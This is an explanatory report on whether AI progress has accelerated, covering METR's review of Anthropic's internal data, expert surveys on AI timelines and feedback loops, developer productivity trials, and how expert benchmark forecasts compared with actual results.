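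Noahpinion sums up the reasons behind Naam's view, published on 27 September 2026. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each further gain in AI's ability should speed up research less than the one before, while keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no acceleration in the overall rate of progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion also cites, find that progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it is getting more expensive. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

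A feedback loop can be too weak to cause runaway growth and still keep progress faster than it used to be. Naam expects AI to advance very quickly compared with almost any other technology, so his argument does not rule out a lasting trend. METR's report, published six weeks later, undermined his claim that there was no acceleration more than it did his other claims, because METR had seen scores for models that he could not have known about.

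### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to deliver two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached this threshold. But in May, METR (2026) had reviewed the case Anthropic made in its February risk report and found that the case overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before AI could do all of the research.

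METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, counts of code, and records of how much Anthropic's staff used AI. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Zvi reports that Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. However, two Anthropic researchers who work on this subject met with METR frequently and helped with the analysis.

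Many people at METR had not expected to find much acceleration. METR reasoned that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power, so some other input would have to grow a great deal. This reasoning comes from METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German.

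The main published evidence is METR's estimate that AECI scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had given 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. The Indian Express lists three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave about twice the old rate.

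METR says in its summary that it is confident the speed-up did not come from training compute growing faster. This removes the simplest explanation but does not by itself exclude gains from using that compute differently. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR did not think they could explain why it had continued.

The paper's best estimate is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, and the causes simply add up, AI adds 0.8 times the earlier rate and the other causes add 0.2 times. Progress would then be 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and 1.8 times as fast if only AI's contribution remained.

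Some of the support for the guess that AI caused the speed-up is public. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their work a great deal, though METR gave little weight to polls in which staff rated their own productivity. Rodriguez reports that Claude was doing almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish early in the year and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision. The speed-up also began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, which makes the timing weaker evidence that AI was responsible. The argument that AI must be the cause because other explanations fail also depends on having considered every other explanation.

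METR looked for shortages of algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments that were likely to slow progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant obstacle, but it is not confident in this result because its view changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell which shortage came closest to slowing progress.

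The agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages before the redactions. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the removed information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

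### How METR's judgment differs from its measurement

News reports tended to merge two figures that happen to be close, the measured growth of a benchmark index and the estimate METR staff reached after weighing everything they saw.

| | Measurement | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AECI scores of Anthropic's models | Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks |
| Comparison | Since October 2025, against earlier | As of October 2026, against March 2024 to October 2025 |
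| Central figure | 1.9 times | About 2 times |
| Range | 1.5 to 2.8, a 95% confidence interval | 1.3 to 3, values that would not surprise METR |
| Basis | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | The scores, interviews and internal data, much of it redacted |

The confidence interval covers only statistical uncertainty in the fitted rates, not the possibility that the AECI is the wrong thing to measure or that the earlier baseline was unusually slow. METR had to use its judgment to allow for both, which is one reason its wider range goes as low as 1.3. It also had reasons to extend the range upward, since some growth rates had recently increased further and the AECI has at times risen more slowly than the models' practical effects. METR attached no probability to the wider range, so it isn't a second confidence interval.

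People who have seen the same evidence can also disagree. METR acknowledges disagreement and considerable uncertainty within its team. Most, but not all, of the project's staff came to think the rate had roughly doubled. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the redacted findings together.

For outsiders, the main difference is that they can check the measurement much more easily than the judgment. Ord's alternative fit is a good challenge to the 1.9 figure but a weaker one to the judgment because, as the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied, the scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion. They are the part of the analysis that Anthropic did not redact. METR also says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. A reader can reasonably give that some weight, since METR began with the opposite expectation and, according to KSL's *Anthropic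 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies do give it access and free use of their models. But doing so still means trusting METR, because outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence.

Neither figure is a forecast. METR came closest to one with its low-confidence finding on obstacles, which covers 12 months. That finding is evidence against an early end to the speed-up, but it does not extend to 2028.

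### What moved opinion between May and November

In May 2026, Todd reviewed the case for a new acceleration and concluded that it was too early to tell. The time horizon was close to its trend, but Mythos was harder to judge. Outside analysts thought it was on trend on the ECI, while on Anthropic's version of the ECI it looked like about six months of progress in 2.2 months. Todd treated this difference as a complication until a reader pointed out that both estimates came from the same Anthropic data.

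Naam and Zvi disagreed about which models to compare Mythos with. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and found that Mythos broke the trend of earlier Claude models but not the trend of the whole field. Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. If Anthropic was only catching up, its faster pace should end once it had caught up. Greenblatt questioned whether this analysis was meaningful. Zvi thought the right comparison was with earlier Claude models, because Mythos probably shared their weaknesses on these benchmarks and had done well despite them.

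The catch-up explanation has not been ruled out. METR found that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when the comparison is with other companies' models. It suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

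By November the argument no longer depended on one unusual model. METR could point to three newer models, a finding that training compute had not caused the speed-up, and evidence that AI was doing a growing share of the research. Todd himself was by then extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong, and thinks the report makes superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within one or two years much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

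Everyone who changed their mind was responding to the same report, and most could not see its main evidence, so these changes of mind are not independent confirmations. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the shift but worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He gave somewhat under a 50% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by then. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm what the companies had been saying for months.

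Anthropic's position has also changed. In April it judged that the effect of AI was well short of a sustained doubling of its pace, and in August it stated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, just under 2, and judged that the August report understated the acceleration overall. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic stated in a later filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed its threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks", but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

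## What have experts said when asked directly about the pace of AI?

Many of the people who argued in public over METR's November report had been forecasting AI for years. Five days after it came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI researchers good enough for a company to prefer them to its human ones would probably arrive in 2027. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the team's most bullish member, had previously put the chance of that happening before 2029 at 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects similar statements from others, but describes the people making them as a small community whose premises many others dispute. Surveys can reach researchers who would never publish a forecast, though they still miss those who don't reply.

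None of the surveys discussed here asked whether the speed-up will last. They asked researchers whether progress got faster during their careers, whether AI that does research would set off runaway progress, whether current methods are enough, whether the pace will triple before 2029, and how much AI helps them at work. Two researchers could give the same answers to all five questions even if one expects the speed-up to fade in 2028 and the other expects it to continue until 2035.

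### Progress over a career

The longest series of answers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The first round had 352 respondents and included a question about whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their careers. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 65 percent chose the second half, 11 percent chose the first half and 24 percent thought the two were about equal.

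Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to Rose-Hulman's course slides, *Thousand Authors*, a majority again said that progress had sped up, and about a quarter saw no difference.

The question covers a different period for each person. In 2016, a researcher with a twenty-year career was comparing 1996–2006 with 2006–2016, while one who had started in 2012 was comparing 2012–2014 with 2014–2016. Steady exponential progress can also feel like a speed-up, because each doubling adds more than the one before.

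Most researchers surveyed in 2016 already said that AI progress had become faster, eight years before the speed-up that Epoch AI found in benchmark scores. If 65 percent gave that answer again in a new survey, it would be very weak evidence that anything had changed since 2024. A much larger majority would be more informative, but only about past progress.

### Whether AI research will feed on itself

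ESPAI respondents also rated how likely it was that an argument about an extreme feedback loop between AI and AI research was broadly correct. In the 2023 wording, given on the AI Impacts wiki, AI systems do nearly all research and development, so improvements in AI speed up technology, including AI itself. According to the argument, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

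| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

In both rounds, 29% of respondents chose one of the top two answers. Counting each answer as the midpoint of its band gives an average probability of 43% in 2016 and 44% in 2023. The 2023 figures come from 299 people, because each participant got only one of three related questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of about five points. That is small enough to rule out a large shift in opinion, but not a small one.

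Opinion moved surprisingly little over seven years in which language models went from a curiosity to a mass product. One possible reason is that respondents were asked to assume that AI already does nearly all research. Better models make that situation seem closer, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen once it arrived. In 2016 the median respondent also expected a large acceleration eventually, but not a sudden one, giving a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years.

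The threshold is also far above anything seen so far. METR estimates that the pace of progress at one company has roughly doubled, while the survey question is about a tenfold increase across all technology. A researcher could expect AI to keep AI progress at twice its old pace for a decade and still answer "quite unlikely".

Answers depend on the threshold in the question. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about whether AI that does AI research could create a feedback loop. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until its abilities grow beyond human comprehension. That definition has no number or deadline, so a person could accept it but reject the tenfold version.

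The news site Cybernews asked about a much less demanding milestone when it polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. It asked when AI would be able to help create a better version of itself that could then continue the process with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2 percent said this ability already existed, 21.4 percent expected it within two years, 35 percent thought it would take between three and 25 years, and 2.9 percent said it would never happen. About 15 people gave some other answer or none. Nearly half of this small sample therefore thought such a loop already existed or would exist by late 2028, a month before METR published its findings. But the loop can exist and still be too weak to speed up progress much, as Naam argues it is now.

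### How far the expected dates have moved

Forecast dates give indirect evidence about pace. Researchers who expect steady progress and then see it have no reason to change the year in which they expect a given milestone, so if they keep moving that year closer, progress has probably been faster than they expected.

ESPAI's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group thought there was a 50% chance of reaching HLMI. The dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, and the numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

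| Round | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) described the wait as about eight years shorter, but six of those years had passed since the 2016 survey. The date then moved 12 years earlier in the next survey round and another five in the one after.

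The largest revision came in the October 2023 round, before the 2024 speed-up in benchmark scores. That was nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT and a year before the first reasoning models. Researchers may have been reacting more to what AI could suddenly do, or to the attention it was getting, than to any change in the rate of improvement. Each round also reached different people, which could account for part of the shift.

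The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than any particular year. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% date in the 2024 round was 2098, which is 56 years later than the date for all tasks. But the date for occupations has also moved closer, from 2164 in the 2022 round to 2116 in 2023.

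AI Impacts published the 2024 round of its ESPAI survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. The first reasoning models had come out only three months earlier, and the speed-up at Anthropic didn't begin until almost a year later. The latest ESPAI results therefore show what researchers thought before most of the evidence now under debate existed.

The surveys also leave out many of the people closest to that evidence. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10 percent) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. These researchers are the most likely to know what is driving the speed-up, although they also have a financial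 interest in it.

In the 2024 round, 34 percent of respondents said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29 percent chose the current pace and 34 percent a slower one. The share in favour of a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 percent. These answers show what pace respondents want, not how fast they think AI is progressing, since a researcher who wants AI to slow down may be convinced that it is speeding up.

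### Whether current methods are enough

If current methods are close to their limits, a speed-up that depends on them should fade. The Cybernews poll included a question on whether these methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech, 52.4 percent of the researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2 percent thought current methods might be enough and 19.4 percent thought they were enough. With 103 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it isn't clear that most researchers think a breakthrough is needed.

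In the same poll, 22.3 percent said AGI already existed, and 3.9 percent said it was impossible. People who disagree that much about whether AGI has arrived probably mean different things by the term, even when given a definition, so their answers about what it requires will differ too.

Whether current methods can reach AGI is also only loosely related to whether the speed-up will last. Current methods could fall short of AGI and still keep the time horizon doubling every four months through 2028. If they don't, a new method might take over in time, as reasoning models did in 2024.

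### A forecast of threefold acceleration

The pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025 came closer to a testable question about pace because it specified a measure, a threshold and a period. The institute recruited eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, so called for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site. Five of the specialists had an advanced degree in a relevant field or had done machine learning research. METR does not consider them representative of AI experts.

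The measure was "effective compute", which combines bigger computers and better algorithms into one number. Its growth between an old model and a new one is how many times the old model's computing power a team would need to match the new model, if the team had only the algorithms of the old model's time and about three months to adapt them to a larger computer. If the new model used twice as much computing power and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold.

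Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. METR calls this a threefold acceleration because a year's worth of progress would take four months.

Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, or a millionfold in total. The table shows which later patterns would count.

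| Pace over two years, compared with 2018–2024 | Growth in effective compute | Counts as threefold? |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 100-fold | No |
| Twice as fast, and it stays that way afterwards | 10,000-fold | No |
| Three times as fast | 1,000,000-fold | Yes |
| Five times as fast for one year, then the same as before | 1,000,000-fold | Yes |

A lasting doubling of the pace therefore doesn't count, but a large enough one-year burst does. So nobody can convert the participants' probabilities into probabilities of a lasting trend, even though the question was precise.

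The median specialist gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration was unlikely in physical computing power and most likely in post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training on large amounts of data.

The institute then asked for the same probability assuming AI had reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% for specialists and 18% for superforecasters. The gap between the groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete on such projects would settle most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration.

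The specialists' median hardly moved, from 20% overall to 20.5% given the milestone. One person could consistently give both answers only if they thought that reaching the milestone would be little evidence of acceleration, or that AI was nearly certain to reach it. Someone who would drop to 5% without the milestone, for example, must think it about 97% likely. This reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to group medians. With eight people, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so several people can change their answers without moving it.

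Both the specialists and the superforecasters thought they would learn little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, partly because many already expected this by 2027. The specialists thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

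The groups disagreed most about the consequences. They gave probabilities for four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption in one year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, and the specialists' were all above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. The specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

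#### How demanding was the threshold?

Since the comparison is with 2018–2024, any speed-up after 2024 counts towards the threefold total. We can use the ECI for a rough check if we assume that each point represents the same proportional growth in effective compute, and that the non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year also held before 2023. The threshold would then be 18 points a year for two years. The best public scores rose by 17 points a year from September 2024 to November 2026.

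By this rough conversion, the event to which the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance had almost happened by November 2026. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, and METR's definition has a hypothetical expert panel judge which models are equally capable, rather than using benchmark scores. Still, participants who pictured three times the 2025 pace were forecasting something much harder to reach than the question required. METR saw signs in participants' written explanations that some had understood the definitions differently than it intended.

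METR treats the results as suggestive only, because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. A larger study by the economist Ezra Karger and others had 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants compared three scenarios for how far AI will have advanced by 2030. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that superforecasters again leaned towards slower progress than the AI specialists, but the groups' answers were rather similar and people within each group disagreed widely. Each scenario describes a level of ability in 2030, which AI could reach through steady progress or through a burst followed by a slowdown.

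### Reports from people who use AI at work

People who use AI every day can misjudge how much it helps them, although they might notice a speed-up in AI progress before it appears in any benchmark. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed the tasks they planned to do. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed that AI had cut their time by roughly a fifth, an error of about 40 percentage points.

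In August 2025, METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that this time AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the new developers, the reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

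METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to say no. Trials like this are the best check on people's impressions, but they become harder to run and less reliable as AI becomes more useful.

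METR therefore also uses questionnaires. For a survey it published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. Speed and value can change by different amounts. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour when it would otherwise have taken a week, but if the dashboard isn't important, the work has become only slightly more valuable.

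The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways: how long the same work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without it. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had expected the first and third questions to give nearly the same result, but they did not. Anthropic's staff surveys have generally asked about speed, and METR expects that question to exaggerate the gain.

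The developer trial gives a sense of how large the error could be. Working three times as fast means spending 67 percent less time on the same tasks. If people were again too optimistic by 40 percentage points, the real saving would be 27 percent, and they would be working about 1.4 times as fast. There is no reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools, but METR knows of no other study that has compared perceived and measured gains in the same group.

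Other details suggest exaggeration. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the finished work of two and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

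The survey did include one question about change over time. The median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. That is an increase of about half in the first year and an expected quarter in the second. Taken at face value, these answers mean that AI's help keeps increasing, but far more slowly than the 2.35-fold a year that a lasting doubling would need under Greenblatt's formula.

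Most of these people don't work at the leading AI companies, where the gains may be growing faster. They also gave all three figures in one sitting, and someone who remembers little about how useful AI was a year ago can easily give figures that rise steadily. METR would like to ask the same people the same questions again. Their answers in March 2027 could show whether the gain they report has reached 2.5, although both figures would still be self-reports.

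## What do experts' benchmark forecasts imply, and how accurate were they?

A forecast of a benchmark score on a future date implies a rate of progress, so benchmark forecasts come closer than opinion surveys to showing whether experts expect a speed-up to last. In 2025 and early 2026, the median forecast from the main expert panel mostly implied progress at the rate from before the speed-up or slower, but scores kept rising at the faster rate.

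To find the rate in a forecast, count the doublings. If the time horizon is *H*₀ now and someone expects it to reach *H*₁ in *t* months, the implied doubling time is

*t* / log₂(*H*₁ / *H*₀)

Someone who expects one hour to become four hours within a year is forecasting two doublings, or one every six months. That is slightly faster than the old rate of a doubling every seven months and much slower than the new rate of a doubling every four months.

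### Who is on the panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

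Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and the rules for deciding the outcome. For most quantities, panelists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, so they see a 50% chance that the outcome will fall between those percentiles. Each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts contribute about equally to the overall spread. Experts earn about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy. The institute calculates the prizes with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best score on average when they report what they believe. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90.

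People at the leading AI companies made up 18 percent of the experts invited but only 8 percent of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many who worry about advanced AI, made up 14 percent of those invited and 28 percent of those who answered. Reweighting the answers to correct for this hardly changed the results, but it can't correct for differences within a group. For example, the company researchers who answered may have been less bullish than those who didn't.

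### A forecast at the old rate

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and panelists forecast how long it would be by the end of the year. The table converts their median forecasts over the 8.4 months from the survey's opening to the end of the year.

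| Forecast or rate | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.0 hours | 8.4 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| Old rate | 3.4 hours | 7 months |
| New rate | 6.4 hours | 4 months |

The experts' median forecast is almost exactly what the old growth rate would produce. But METR (2026) had already reported the new, faster rate in January, estimating that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled every three and a half months. At least half of the experts therefore gave a forecast that would be right only if growth soon slowed to the old rate or below it.

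A rate calculated over eight months is sensitive to the starting figure. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent. If the 1.5 hours were too high by that much, a forecast of 3.4 hours would imply a doubling every 5.6 months. But the model that set the record came out before the survey opened. If it came out two months before, the implied doubling time is nearly nine months. Either way, the median expert forecast slower growth than the new rate.

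On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Measured in doublings, this result already covered nearly nine tenths of the growth the median expert expected by December. The horizon would have to grow by only another 10 percent in almost eight months to reach the median forecast of 3.4 hours.

The forecast could still look accurate, because METR had added no newer model to its public list by September. If METR publishes nothing higher by 31 December, the official figure will be 3.1 hours, slightly below the experts' forecast.

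The institute also asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. If the horizon grew from 1.5 hours in April, it would reach eight hours in February 2027 at the new rate and in September 2027 at the old one. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 would mean a doubling every 39 months, less than a fifth of the old rate.

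Probably few experts expected such a collapse. The two medians may come from different people, and people may allow for delays when asked for a year that they don't think of when asked for a number of hours. A single converted forecast is not a reliable guide to a group's view of the trend, since the same panel's answers in one survey implied the old rate on one question and a near standstill on the next.

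*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. LEAP does this, but ESPAI's changing samples make it difficult. In both the first and eighth waves, LEAP panelists rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at 7 and the rise of humans is at 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. However, 15 percent of participants raised their rating by more than a point and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than a point, so the average shift was small compared with the changes in individuals' answers.

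### Scores that stop at 100 percent

Percentage scores can't keep doubling, so they need a different conversion. One option is to use the odds, the share of problems a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. Going from 50 to 80 percent raises the odds from 1 to 4, which is two doublings.

FrontierMath is a set of problems like those a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days solving. In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, the best score was 19 percent. The median expert expected 75 percent by the end of 2030, which means the ratio of solved to unsolved problems would double about every 18 months. The best score reached 94 percent by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The ratio had doubled about every 2.3 months, nearly eight times as fast as the median forecast implied. Only 23 percent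 of the experts had given a median forecast of 90 percent or higher for 2030.

The record score later resumed its very steep rise, but the experts had some reason for caution. Epoch AI had measured a score of about 18.7 percent for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. Six months or more later, the record was still 19 percent, so the data looked like a one-off jump followed by a plateau.

In LEAP's fourth wave, which covered AI research and ran in November and December 2025, experts forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially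 underestimating progress.

A reader objected that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four previous leaders had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. With 15 problems, a score of 33 percent has a standard error of about 12 points, so luck could explain part of the gap. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since Todd gives a best score of 53 percent by the end of 2025.

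Respondents in the fifth wave forecast when AI would beat the score that superforecasters set in 2024 on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that recruits superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI is being compared with a human score that has not been updated since 2024.

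Results were similar in a contest where people and AI forecast the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that professional forecasters' lead over the best AI forecasters shrank from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI has roughly matched the professionals but not beaten them, so the 2028 forecast could still prove right, though 2030 looks late.

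#### Scenarios instead of scores

Forecasts about broad scenarios are harder to convert into rates. In the first wave, experts estimated on average that 23% of panelists would choose the "rapid" progress scenario in 2030 and 28% would choose "slow". These estimates differ from probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the difference. One panelist thought that if METR's time-horizon trend continued, by 2030 AI would do tasks that take people weeks or months, and called that moderate progress. Another expected much the same from the same trend but called it rapid. The second panelist took the trend to be four- to tenfold growth a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 to 6 months. The two disagreed about what longer time horizons would mean for the world, so their choice of scenarios doesn't show whether they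 expected different rates.

Later waves asked panelists to assume a pace of AI progress and forecast its consequences. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rapid progress to raise economic growth in advanced economies to 5% a year in 2050, from about 2% over the past two decades. These forecasts help show why the pace matters, but they don't estimate how likely it is to last.

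### Forecasters who kept up

Not every group underestimated progress. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, collected forecasts from 421 people for the end of that year, and Epoch AI scored them. The table's last column compares the median forecaster's expected gain with the actual gain, using log odds for percentages and the raw score for RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected gain as a share of actual gain |
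|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 144% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 52% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 99% |

On the middle question of the five, the median forecaster expected 94 percent of the progress that took place. The shares are rough because o3 came out while the survey was open and raised some of the starting scores. On FrontierMath, it raised the best score from 2 to about 24 percent, by OpenAI's count. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result before o3 came out and about 10 percent above it afterward, so forecasters who had seen the jump overreacted slightly but were still more accurate.

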